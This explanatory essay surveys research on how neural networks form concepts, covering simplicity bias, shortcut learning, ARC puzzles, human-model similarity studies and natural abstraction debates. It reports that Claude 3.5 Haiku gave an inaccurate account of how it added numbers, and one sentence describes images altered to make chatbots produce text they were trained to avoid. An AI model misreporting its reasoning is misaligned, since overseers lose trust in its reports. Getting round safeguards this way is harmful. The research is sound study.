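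The researchers set a network's weights at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. A learner with no bias would almost never produce the same function twice, but the networks produced some functions again and again. To measure how simple these were, the researchers used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string mostly repeats earlier parts of itself. A string of 128 zeros is very simple, while a record of 128 coin tosses is usually complex. If K is a function's complexity, its probability was roughly proportional to

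2^(−K)

The rate at which a function's probability falls with its complexity matters because there are so many complex functions. Suppose there are about a thousand functions with a complexity of 10 bits and about a billion with a complexity of 30. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, any particular 30-bit function is about a million times less likely than any particular 10-bit one. But there are also about a million times more 30-bit functions, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function of either complexity. If each extra bit reduced the probability by only 30%, the network would be more than 800 times as likely to produce a 30-bit function as a 10-bit one.

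Researchers had measured this preference for simple functions before, for example in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). But they couldn't easily change it, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues found that in networks with a certain kind of unit, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the preference. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker preferences on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64.

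About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 answers, so a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. When the right function was simple, networks with the usual preference for simple functions did much better than the altered ones. Both did badly when it was very complex, and the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that does well on every function. The altered networks still heavily favoured simple functions, with the simplest about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this preference was too weak to outweigh the number of complex functions.

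*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports similar results with handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks with a stronger preference for simplicity made fewer mistakes on new digits, and their advantage shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels. In 2022, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found a related preference in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Mingard and colleagues think newer models probably also have useful biases well beyond simplicity.

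Feldman found the same kind of bias in people, who learn a category more easily when a short formula describes it. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. An image network builds its categories from the brightness of individual pixels, so a category that is simple for the network may be one that no person would notice.

### Invisible features and textures

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that real categories of photographs have predictive features that people can't see. For example, they changed the pixels of a dog photograph very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person, and trained a new network on the altered photographs and their new labels.

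The new network classified 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In a stricter version, the researchers gave all the dogs the same wrong label, so that everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The network was still right 44% of the time. It must have learned from the tiny changes, and those changes must resemble patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in photographs.

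A category that relies on such patterns is based on structure that people can't see. It isn't arbitrary in the strict sense, because membership predicts something. However, some tiny changes seem to exploit only flaws in a particular network. Preetum Nakkiran showed in the same year that researchers can construct changes that fool one network but from which another network learns nothing useful.

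Newer networks still have this weakness. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks to resist such changes and reported a record for the same ten kinds of photograph. Their best network was right about 74% of the time when an attacker could alter the pixels slightly, compared with roughly 90% for people. Models that combine images with language are vulnerable too. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues altered pictures so that chatbots responded with text their developers had trained them to avoid.

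People can see textures but rarely classify objects by them. Also in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two, they chose the shape 96% of the time. A widely used image network classified the pictures by texture 78% of the time. After the researchers trained the same architecture on pictures with scrambled textures, it classified by shape 81% of the time, so the bias toward texture came largely from the training images.

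Larger models have come closer to human results on this test. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that an image network with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found that models combining images with language also favoured shape more than older networks did, though less than people do, and that the wording of the question could change how strongly they favoured it.

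The test may also exaggerate the original difference because it forces a choice between two features and leaves out others. In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of feature at a time from ordinary pictures and concluded that the older networks rely mainly on local pieces of shape, such as the edge of an ear.

### When one feature is enough

The way networks learn can keep them from using a second feature once the first one works. Suppose a network is learning to recognise wolves, and every wolf in its training pictures stands on snow. Training strengthens each useful feature in proportion to the remaining error, which is

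1 − p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. At first p is 0.5, so the error is 0.5, and training strengthens both the snow and the shape of the muzzle. If the network picks up on snow quickly and p reaches 0.982, the error is only 0.018. The muzzle then gains strength about 28 times more slowly than before. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect in 2021 and called it gradient starvation.

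In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues showed that neural networks can learn the simpler of two features and ignore the other completely. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a lorry. Either half was enough to give the right answer. When they later shuffled the digits, which were the simpler feature, the networks' accuracy fell to chance, but shuffling the vehicles made no difference.

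*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues from such cases that if a problem took nature millions of years to solve, a trivial solution to it probably relies on superficial features. This can be reconciled with Mingard and colleagues' view that simplicity explains why networks generalise at all. A preference for simple functions can help a network with new pictures that resemble its training pictures and still mislead it when wolves appear without snow.

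Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2022 that networks relying on the backgrounds of pictures had often learned to recognise the objects as well. Retraining only the last layer, on pictures in which the background didn't indicate the answer, was enough to make the networks use what they had learned about the objects. In 2023 Ruixiang Tang and colleagues found that larger language models relied more than smaller ones on misleading clues in the prompt's examples, such as a particular word that always went with one answer.

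### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well without representing what causes the thing it predicts. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, as they report in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Its predictions were very accurate. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, on which the force between two bodies is proportional to

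m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

One test relies on the fact that a learner's inductive bias shows in how it generalises from a few examples. Researchers gave a model a small amount of further training on the force at each point of an orbit. If the model had already organised its predictions around Newton's law, it should have predicted other forces correctly. Instead, the formula they found to fit its answers was nonsensical.

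*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) asks why this happened, since more data hadn't helped. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. A model that receives a long stretch of a planet's path can do what Kepler did, fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. If it receives only the last two positions, it has much less of a curve to fit. But it can use a simple rule:

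next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last corrects for gravity. Models given a long history fitted ellipses, while those given only two positions developed something closer to Newton's account. Part of the evidence comes from linear decoders, which can find information that a model doesn't use. Still, the result suggests that the first model could have represented force, but its task didn't require it. This fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, since learners in the same world formed different abstractions under different pressures.

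### Arithmetic from many small rules

In 2025, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models do arithmetic internally. They found that many individual neurons responded to rough properties of the numbers or the answer, such as whether the answer lay in a certain range, and that the combined effect of these neurons favoured the right answer. They found no single procedure like the one children learn at school.

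Suppose a model has to work out 226 − 68. One neuron might favour answers between 150 and 180, another answers ending in 8, and a third answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. None of these neurons can subtract, but 158 is the only number that satisfies all three. The researchers found that switching off the neurons that matched a problem caused the models to make more mistakes on it than switching off other neurons did. This meets Freiesleben's condition that removing the relevant part should change what the network does.

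Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found more order in the same behaviour. They reported in 2025 that some of these models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by something like turning the hands of a clock. Both accounts could be partly right, because neurons that respond to ranges and remainders might be part of this procedure.

A model's own description of its reasoning isn't enough to establish which concepts it learned. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network computed the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

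### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Tests of abstract reasoning try to rule out memorised answers by giving a model puzzles it hasn't seen. François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes an easier set of puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues designed around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different".

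In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) judged that no system was close to forming humanlike abstractions. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between people and GPT-4 on ConceptARC. Scores have since risen quickly. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of a hidden set of ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues then gave a different set to a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which solved 76% on a low-effort setting and 88% on a high-effort one.

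Newer models have scored close to the maximum on the original puzzles, which Chollet and colleagues now call ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments instead.

However, a correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked three models to state their rule along with their answer to each of 480 ConceptARC puzzles. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and could run code. People had solved the same puzzles as pictures in an earlier study. The researchers judged by hand whether each rule expressed the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong.

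| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid, which is how a human participant described the rule. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer for that grid, but it depends on which digit stands for which colour, just as the even-letter rule depends on the English names of objects.

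If models rely on such rules, changing the digits should make them less accurate. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from about 79% to 65% on public puzzles of the original ARC type, and from 23% to 15% on the harder second version. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, so the model had probably become used to the digits in training.

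The human figure in the table is less certain than it looks because the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which seems unlikely, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. Scores can also understate a model's abilities. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It got fewer than 6% of these grids right when it couldn't run code, so a score can depend heavily on a model's tools.

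### Using the same rule in other ways

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five other uses. For each of 400 ARC puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, pick out examples that broke it, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

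Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid for about 88% of the puzzles but passed all five tests on only 38%. Across five models, the gap between these two rates was 25 to 52 percentage points. The models' ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests nearly twice as often (39% against 21%). On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests on more than 8%.

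Some of this drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass more tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers compared two ways of asking five more questions on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Asking one question of each kind exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, slightly more often than asking five questions of a single kind (20.2%).

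Models also gave answers that contradicted correct programs they had written for the same puzzle. Some contradiction is expected, because a wrong answer will usually contradict a correct program, and the models answered each question without seeing their earlier work. The contradictions still show that the models could express the right rule and fail to apply it. Most of the tests used settings that limit how long a model reasons, so newer models with more time to reason might show a smaller gap between expressing a rule and applying it.

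In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) kept the usual task but asked for ten grids per puzzle. They used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts and tested open-weight models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of puzzles and all ten right in 23%. It got 63% of all grids right, so if its successes were independent, it would have got all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles. It therefore seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others.

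Too few examples may be part of the reason. Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller network from scratch. With three examples of each puzzle, it got all ten grids right for 2% of puzzles, and with 24 examples, for 58%. Three examples fit many possible rules, just as six labelled cards left four ways to sort the other two. Extra examples eliminate most of the wrong rules.

The researchers also compared the patterns of activity that different puzzles produced in Qwen3.5-27B. They measured how often two puzzles that shared a property produced more similar activity than two that didn't, where chance is 50%. In the layer with the strongest effect, this happened 73% of the time for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% of the time for puzzles with the same intended concept. The result for operations hardly changed when the researchers compared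 only puzzles that looked alike. So the model appears to have an abstraction that covers many different puzzles, but it groups them more by what the solver has to do than by ideas such as "inside". The researchers haven't yet tested whether changing this activity changes the model's answers.

### Whether people do any better

People use patchy heuristics too, so it may be unfair to expect more of a machine. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew a curve, although a ball travels straight once nothing pushes it sideways. The students had presumably thrown and caught balls for years. Like the orbit model, they could predict motion well enough for ordinary purposes without having learned the correct law. People also fall into learning traps, where they settle on one feature when two matter.

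Adding by many small rules is not strong evidence that a model lacks a concept of addition, because heuristics can still pick out a category and support inferences over the range where they work. This point is a weaker response to the worry that high test scores may not show understanding. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that an exam can test people's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in familiar ways. A student who answers those questions correctly can usually answer related ones. If a model misunderstands in other ways, the same score is weaker evidence that it understands.

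There is some evidence that people and models misunderstand the tasks differently. When people in the ConceptARC study gave an unintended rule, they still tended to describe objects and shapes, whereas the models more often described cells, rows and numbers. However, the people worked from pictures and the models from digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people given only the digits might use similar shortcuts, and note that no one has tested this. They argue that others took high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, but that the scores alone can't establish it.

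The five-part test has no proper human comparison either. For the new puzzles, Beger and colleagues checked only that at least one member of their team who hadn't written the puzzle could produce the right grid. People might also fail to repair a faulty example or find a possible input for a rule they had just used correctly. Until researchers give people the same digits and five tests, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the learners and how much from how they were tested.

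## Comparisons of machine concepts with human ones

In one task, psychologists show someone three things and ask which is least like the other two. The choices reveal what that person treats as similar. Researchers can ask a model the same question, and the task suits both people and models because it requires no category names and has no right answer.

### Odd ones out and similarity matrices

The third item gives context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato, milk and a table. People would probably pick out the table, because the others are food. If wine replaced the table, they might pick out the tomato. With enough different third items, how often people keep two objects together is a good measure of how similar they find the two.

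Some networks can't answer questions, so researchers calculate their choices, using a method that *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes. A network represents each picture as a list of numbers. To measure the similarity of two pictures, researchers multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Suppose a network represents a kettle as (1, 3), a teapot as (2, 3) and a dog as (3, 0). The similarity of the kettle and the teapot is 1 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 11. The full set of results is a similarity matrix:

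| | Kettle | Teapot | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Teapot | 11 | 13 | 6 |
| Dog | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The kettle and the teapot are the most similar pair, so the dog is the odd one out.

Researchers compare the two systems' similarity matrices, which have the same rows and columns. They can't compare the lists of numbers directly, because the systems may have different numbers of units, and a unit in one may not correspond to any unit in the other. If people keep the kettle with the teapot 90% of the time, the teapot with the dog 20% and the kettle with the dog 10%, the correlation between these figures and the network's similarities of 11, 6 and 3 is about 0.97.

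No model can predict every human choice, because people disagree. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from this disagreement that even an ideal model would match people's choices about 68% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Concepts taken from language models predicted the choices less accurately than this estimated limit.

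### Which dimensions people and models share

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) looks for the dimensions behind the choices, because a single score can't show what two systems agree about. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices each from GPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which was given pictures, and compared them with 4.7 million human choices. The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion sets of three, so the researchers sampled less than half a percent of them.

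Their method gives every object a weight on each dimension, and most of the weights are zero. Two objects are similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. About 60 dimensions were enough to predict each system's choices nearly as well as the method could. The researchers kept 66 for each model because an earlier analysis of people had found 66, so the equal numbers aren't evidence that the models and people agree.

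| Where the dimensions appeared | Examples |
|---|---|
| People and both models | Animals, food, electronics, transport |
| People only | White, red, black, tubular, spherical |
| Models only | Vegetables, frozen treats, headwear, livestock |

The dimensions also contained much of the information in ordinary categories. The researchers used them to sort objects into 18 categories and got 83% right with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's, compared with about 10% by chance. The models' dimensions also corresponded to activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

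People may have a concept even if it doesn't appear as a separate dimension in the human list. Du and colleagues point out that people may treat vegetables as part of a broader food dimension. GPT-3.5 also had only written descriptions, which may have made colour and shape less important to its choices. According to Xinhua (2025), models that handle both pictures and text matched people's choice patterns better. Both main models are now old, so newer ones may differ from people in other ways.

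Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found a different imbalance in VGG-16, an older network trained to classify photographs. They calculated the network's choices for 20 million sets of three pictures and derived 70 dimensions from those choices, compared with 68 from people's. Raters who didn't know which dimensions came from the network judged that most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as being food, while the network's were more often visual or a mixture of visual properties and meaning.

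The correlation between the two similarity matrices was 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached about 0.80. But dimensions that looked alike could still group different things. Mahner and colleagues found that the network's animal dimension gave high weights to some cages and pieces of mesh, and low weights to some animals. People and the network also often chose the same odd one out for different reasons, so comparing only their choices would overestimate how far their concepts agreed.

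People relied more on colour and shape than the language models did, but less on visual properties than the image network did. The most likely explanation is that the language models learned largely from text and the image network from labelled images, while people see, handle and talk about objects.

A learner's concepts depend on what it has to predict as well as on the world it sees. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares networks with the same architecture, training pictures and random seeds. Some learned to predict category labels, while others learned to predict a language model's representation of each scene. The networks trained on the language model's representations matched human similarity judgements better.

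### Matching boundaries but not typical members

Two learners can also agree on what belongs to a category but disagree on which members are good examples. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, which people had sorted into 34 categories such as furniture and birds. The study used a standard clustering method to divide each model's representations of the words into as many groups as people had used.

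They compared the groups with a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Every model did better than chance, and the models' best layers scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers also did about as well as many current models. Much of the information in everyday categories must therefore be available from simple patterns in how people use words.

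The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether each model's representation of "bird" was closer to that of "robin" than to that of "penguin". For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. The layers that best separated the categories predicted typicality less well than the input layers did.

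This may partly reflect how the researchers measured typicality. People judge how typical some things are, such as diet foods and trees, by how close they come to an ideal. A word's closeness to its category name probably doesn't capture such ideals. A model might represent robins as typical birds and identify them as such when prompted, even if the distance between "robin" and "bird" doesn't show it.

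Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress more efficiently than people. They give each grouping a score, where lower is better:

score = complexity + distortion

Complexity is the number of bits a group's name provides about which item someone means. Distortion is the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its group, measured in the model's representation. Suppose a model places a robin, a sparrow, a penguin and a seal along a line at 1, 2, 8 and 9. The table compares the groups a clustering method would find with the ones people would use.

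| Groups | Complexity | Distortion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 7.17 | 7.98 |

The human grouping does much worse because this line leaves out feathers and eggs. In the actual tests, the models' groups also scored better than human categories. But the comparison put human categories at a disadvantage, because the clustering method looks for groups with low distortion, and the researchers measured distortion in the same representation the method had used. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that human colour words are nearly as efficient as possible when the measure reflects how people see colour. So the result shows that human categories don't fit the models' representations especially well, but it doesn't show that people compress less efficiently in their own representations.

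Shani and colleagues suggest that the apparent inefficiency lets people reason more flexibly. This is plausible, since a category used for many purposes may have to keep more information than any single purpose requires. But their measurements support the idea only indirectly. They found no reliable relation between a model's score and its results on a broad test of knowledge, and they couldn't test the leading commercial models because those models' internal representations aren't public.

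### Whether models are converging

If the world has one best set of summaries, better models should become more like one another. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that this was happening, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared models trained on text with models trained on pictures by giving the text models captions and the picture models the matching images. The models' representations appeared to grow more alike as the models became more capable, which suggested that they were approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

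Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can inflate these scores. Two unrelated units will usually have a slight accidental correlation across a limited set of pictures. Comparing two layers of 1,000 units each adds up a million such accidents, and because many measures square them, they don't cancel out. For these measures, the similarity expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to

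number of units / number of pictures

Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Even if the models had nothing in common, the best of 2,304 chance results would usually be higher than the best of 144.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that a picture of a dog might go with a description of a kettle. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and found a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If 1 is a perfect match, the corrected score is

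(original score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with anything below zero counted as zero. For example, a large pair of models might score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, while a small pair scores 0.25 with a threshold of 0.05. The corrected scores would be about 0.14 and 0.21, so the small pair would actually be more alike.

The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The table gives the correlation between the language models' ability and their similarity to the image models.

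| Measure of similarity | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment, which compares the whole pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which compares the overall shapes after lining them up | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Share of nearest neighbours in common | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the trend disappeared for the two overall measures, but agreement about which items are closest to one another remained. If one model's nearest neighbours for a dog are a wolf and a fox, a capable model of another kind is likely to have the same ones. Model size does little to distort this measure, because two unrelated models would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, however many units they had.

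Distances varied from model to model, even between close neighbours. In one model the fox might be twice as far from the dog as the wolf is, and in another ten times as far. Two such models would probably give a new animal the same name if they copied the name of its nearest neighbour, but they could still have different thresholds for when an animal is too different to count as a dog.

Gröger and colleagues call their narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is compatible with the original hypothesis, since models that matched in every respect would also share neighbours. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), from EPFL, the Swiss university where two of the researchers work, reports that the MIT team responded constructively. It also says the result complicates the hope that advanced models will be easy to align because they share one understanding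 of the world.

Later papers have tried to define more exactly what the models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes agreement about relations, such as which items are neighbours, from agreement about distances, and examines both across the whole representation and among close neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange standards of agreement in an ordered structure, with full convergence at the top and the shared neighbours that researchers have used as evidence for it near the bottom.

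Shared neighbours could reflect human choices as well as the world itself, because people chose the photographs and wrote the captions and most of the text. A language model and an image model might both place dogs near wolves because the animals are alike, but both might place a candle near a cake because people photograph and mention them together.

### Different features from the same network

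Researchers may not find a unique list of concepts even for a single network. They often look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity by combining a few features from a long list. One feature might respond to percentage signs and another to adverbs such as "often". Some researchers hoped the list would contain the features the network actually uses.

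Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that were identical except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if both features pointed in nearly the same direction. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per run, only 30% were shared. On a smaller model, 42% were. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

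Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so researchers can't dismiss them all as noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not the only one. How much the features differ also depends on the method, since an older type of autoencoder gave more consistent ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs than a comparison of individual features shows. The stable features, which recurred across runs, carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activity and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, but came from small regions of activity that the runs shared and divided up differently. It would therefore be a mistake to treat one run's way of dividing a region as part of the activity itself.

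### Natural abstractions and natural latents

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that many good summaries depend on the structure of the world rather than on how a learner divides it up. His natural abstraction hypothesis therefore predicts that very different learners will come to use the same ones. The standard example is a gas, whose large-scale behaviour can be predicted from its temperature and a few other quantities, so an engineer from another planet would presumably find temperature useful too.

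Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to define such a summary mathematically, as what they call a natural latent. A latent is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but infers. For two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. The parts are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Each part alone is enough to work out the latent, at least approximately.

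Suppose someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. An observer who doesn't know the bias can learn about the second batch from the first, since 700 heads in one suggests about 700 in the other. Once the observer knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, they can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The bias therefore meets the first condition. It also nearly meets the second, because the share of heads in either batch will be within three percentage points of 70% about 96% of the time.

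Other summaries of the same flips fail one of the conditions:

| Summary | Batches independent given it | Each batch reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, nearly |
| Whether the coin favours heads | No | Yes, usually |
| The bias and the result of the very first flip | Yes | No |

Someone who knows only that the coin favours heads can't tell whether to expect 600 heads or 900, so the first batch still helps predict the second. The result of the first flip is an irrelevant detail that nobody could recover from the second batch. The batches also have to be long. If each were a single flip, neither would reveal the bias, and the coin would have no natural latent.

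When a natural latent exists, there is essentially only one. Suppose two learners have summaries A and B, and both summaries meet the conditions exactly. Either batch alone determines A. Given B, the batches are independent, so the first gives no further information about the second. Since both batches determine A, B must already determine it. By the same argument, A determines B. One learner might record the bias as 70% and the other as odds of seven to three, but the information is the same. Wentworth and Lorell proved a version that allows for small errors.

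This only partly answers the worry that useful abstractions needn't be unique. The proof assumes that both learners divide the world into the same parts, have the same expectations about them, and use a natural latent. But someone who bets only on whether the next batch of flips will contain more heads than tails can do well knowing just which side the coin favours, which is simpler than the exact bias and just as useful for that bet. So some learners can have no reason to use a natural latent even when a unique one exists.

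### Sensors and goals

In the forum post *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that two systems share abstractions mainly because the systems are alike. A system with a colour camera might form the concept "blue", while one with a black-and-white camera would not, even if both explored the same place with the same aims. Physical limits also matter, since no amount of instruction would give a tarantula the concept of Bulgaria.

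He uses a small game to separate the effect of goals from these other influences. Two players see the same grid of 36 black and white squares and can change the colour of any square. Both have to use short programs, so they can't store a separate instruction for each square. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. The other earns points for making the outer 20 squares white and the inner 16 black. The first player would probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". Because the players share the same world, sensors and limits, the difference in their concepts would come from their goals.

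Harwood thinks the hypothesis could be saved by restricting it to learners with similar sensors, surroundings, limits and goals. But with enough such restrictions, it would reduce to the claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

One commenter rejected most of these conditions. The commenter agreed that learners need similar surroundings, but argued that differences in sensors matter less as learners become more capable. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, for example, yet they have formed concepts of both. In the commenter's view, learners' goals and limits can also differ, provided they reward a wide range of abilities. The commenter accepted that if capable learners with different goals failed to converge, this would be evidence against the hypothesis.

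Another reply changed the game so that both players shared a board. The first player would then have a reason to learn "rim" and "middle", because those concepts help predict what the second will do. Learners with different goals might come to share concepts this way, although predicting another player's goal is different from adopting it.

The two-player game is therefore good evidence that narrow learners can form different abstractions in the same world, as the orbit models did. It is weaker evidence about learners that have to do many things. Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly point this out, but doing so makes the hypothesis harder to test, because they can explain any disagreement by saying that the learners weren't capable enough.

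### Convergent abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the weaker claim that learners under similar pressures will share abstractions, but that the agreement may depend on something else they have in common. The post draws an analogy with the evolution of body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but have similar bodies, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. Octopuses and squid live in the same water but have no backbone, and they evolved quite different shapes.

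Computation uses energy, so every physical learner benefits from compressing what it knows. Describing every atom in an apple would take something like 10²⁵ numbers, but describing its position and motion takes only a handful. The post therefore predicts that intelligent aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and the idea of a solid object. They would be likely to share concepts such as money and promises only if they studied people.

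The hypothesis also allows machine and human concepts to agree in ordinary cases but differ under strong optimisation, meaning a search through many possibilities for the one that scores highest. An image network and a person may agree about nearly every photograph of an apple, but a search for the picture that the network rates as most apple-like may produce one that doesn't look like an apple to a person. Similarly, tiny changes to a picture can make a network mistake a dog for a cat. The post notes that training on several resolutions at once brought one network's categories closer to human ones, and concludes that these human-like categories depend partly on how a network takes in pictures, as well as on the pictures themselves.

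Some commenters found the distinction between natural and convergent abstractions unclear. If the shared pressures are only to predict well and save resources, they apply to almost any learner, and the two hypotheses become hard to tell apart. Another commenter said the difference lies in the space that learners use to judge similarity. Colours that are close together on one standard scale can be far apart on another, so a cluster is natural only if the space is natural too. Convergent abstractions require only that learners happen to have similar spaces. A defender of natural abstractions replied that stretching or bending the space doesn't stop information theory from identifying the same hidden variable. That is true of a coin's bias, which is the same however the flips are plotted, but it does not show that most everyday categories have such a variable behind them.

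Both hypotheses predict that language models will share many concepts with people, because the models learned from what people wrote. The agreement that Du and colleagues found therefore doesn't favor either hypothesis. A better test would use learners that have never seen human data. Researchers could build a simulated world with known natural latents, then train agents with different sensors, architectures and goals to do many kinds of task in it. If natural abstractions exist in that world, the agents should come to use the same ones as they grow more capable. Researchers would have to alter the agents' relevant internal activity to check that they used those abstractions. If equally capable agents kept different abstractions depending on their sensors or goals, that would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis and fit the convergent one.

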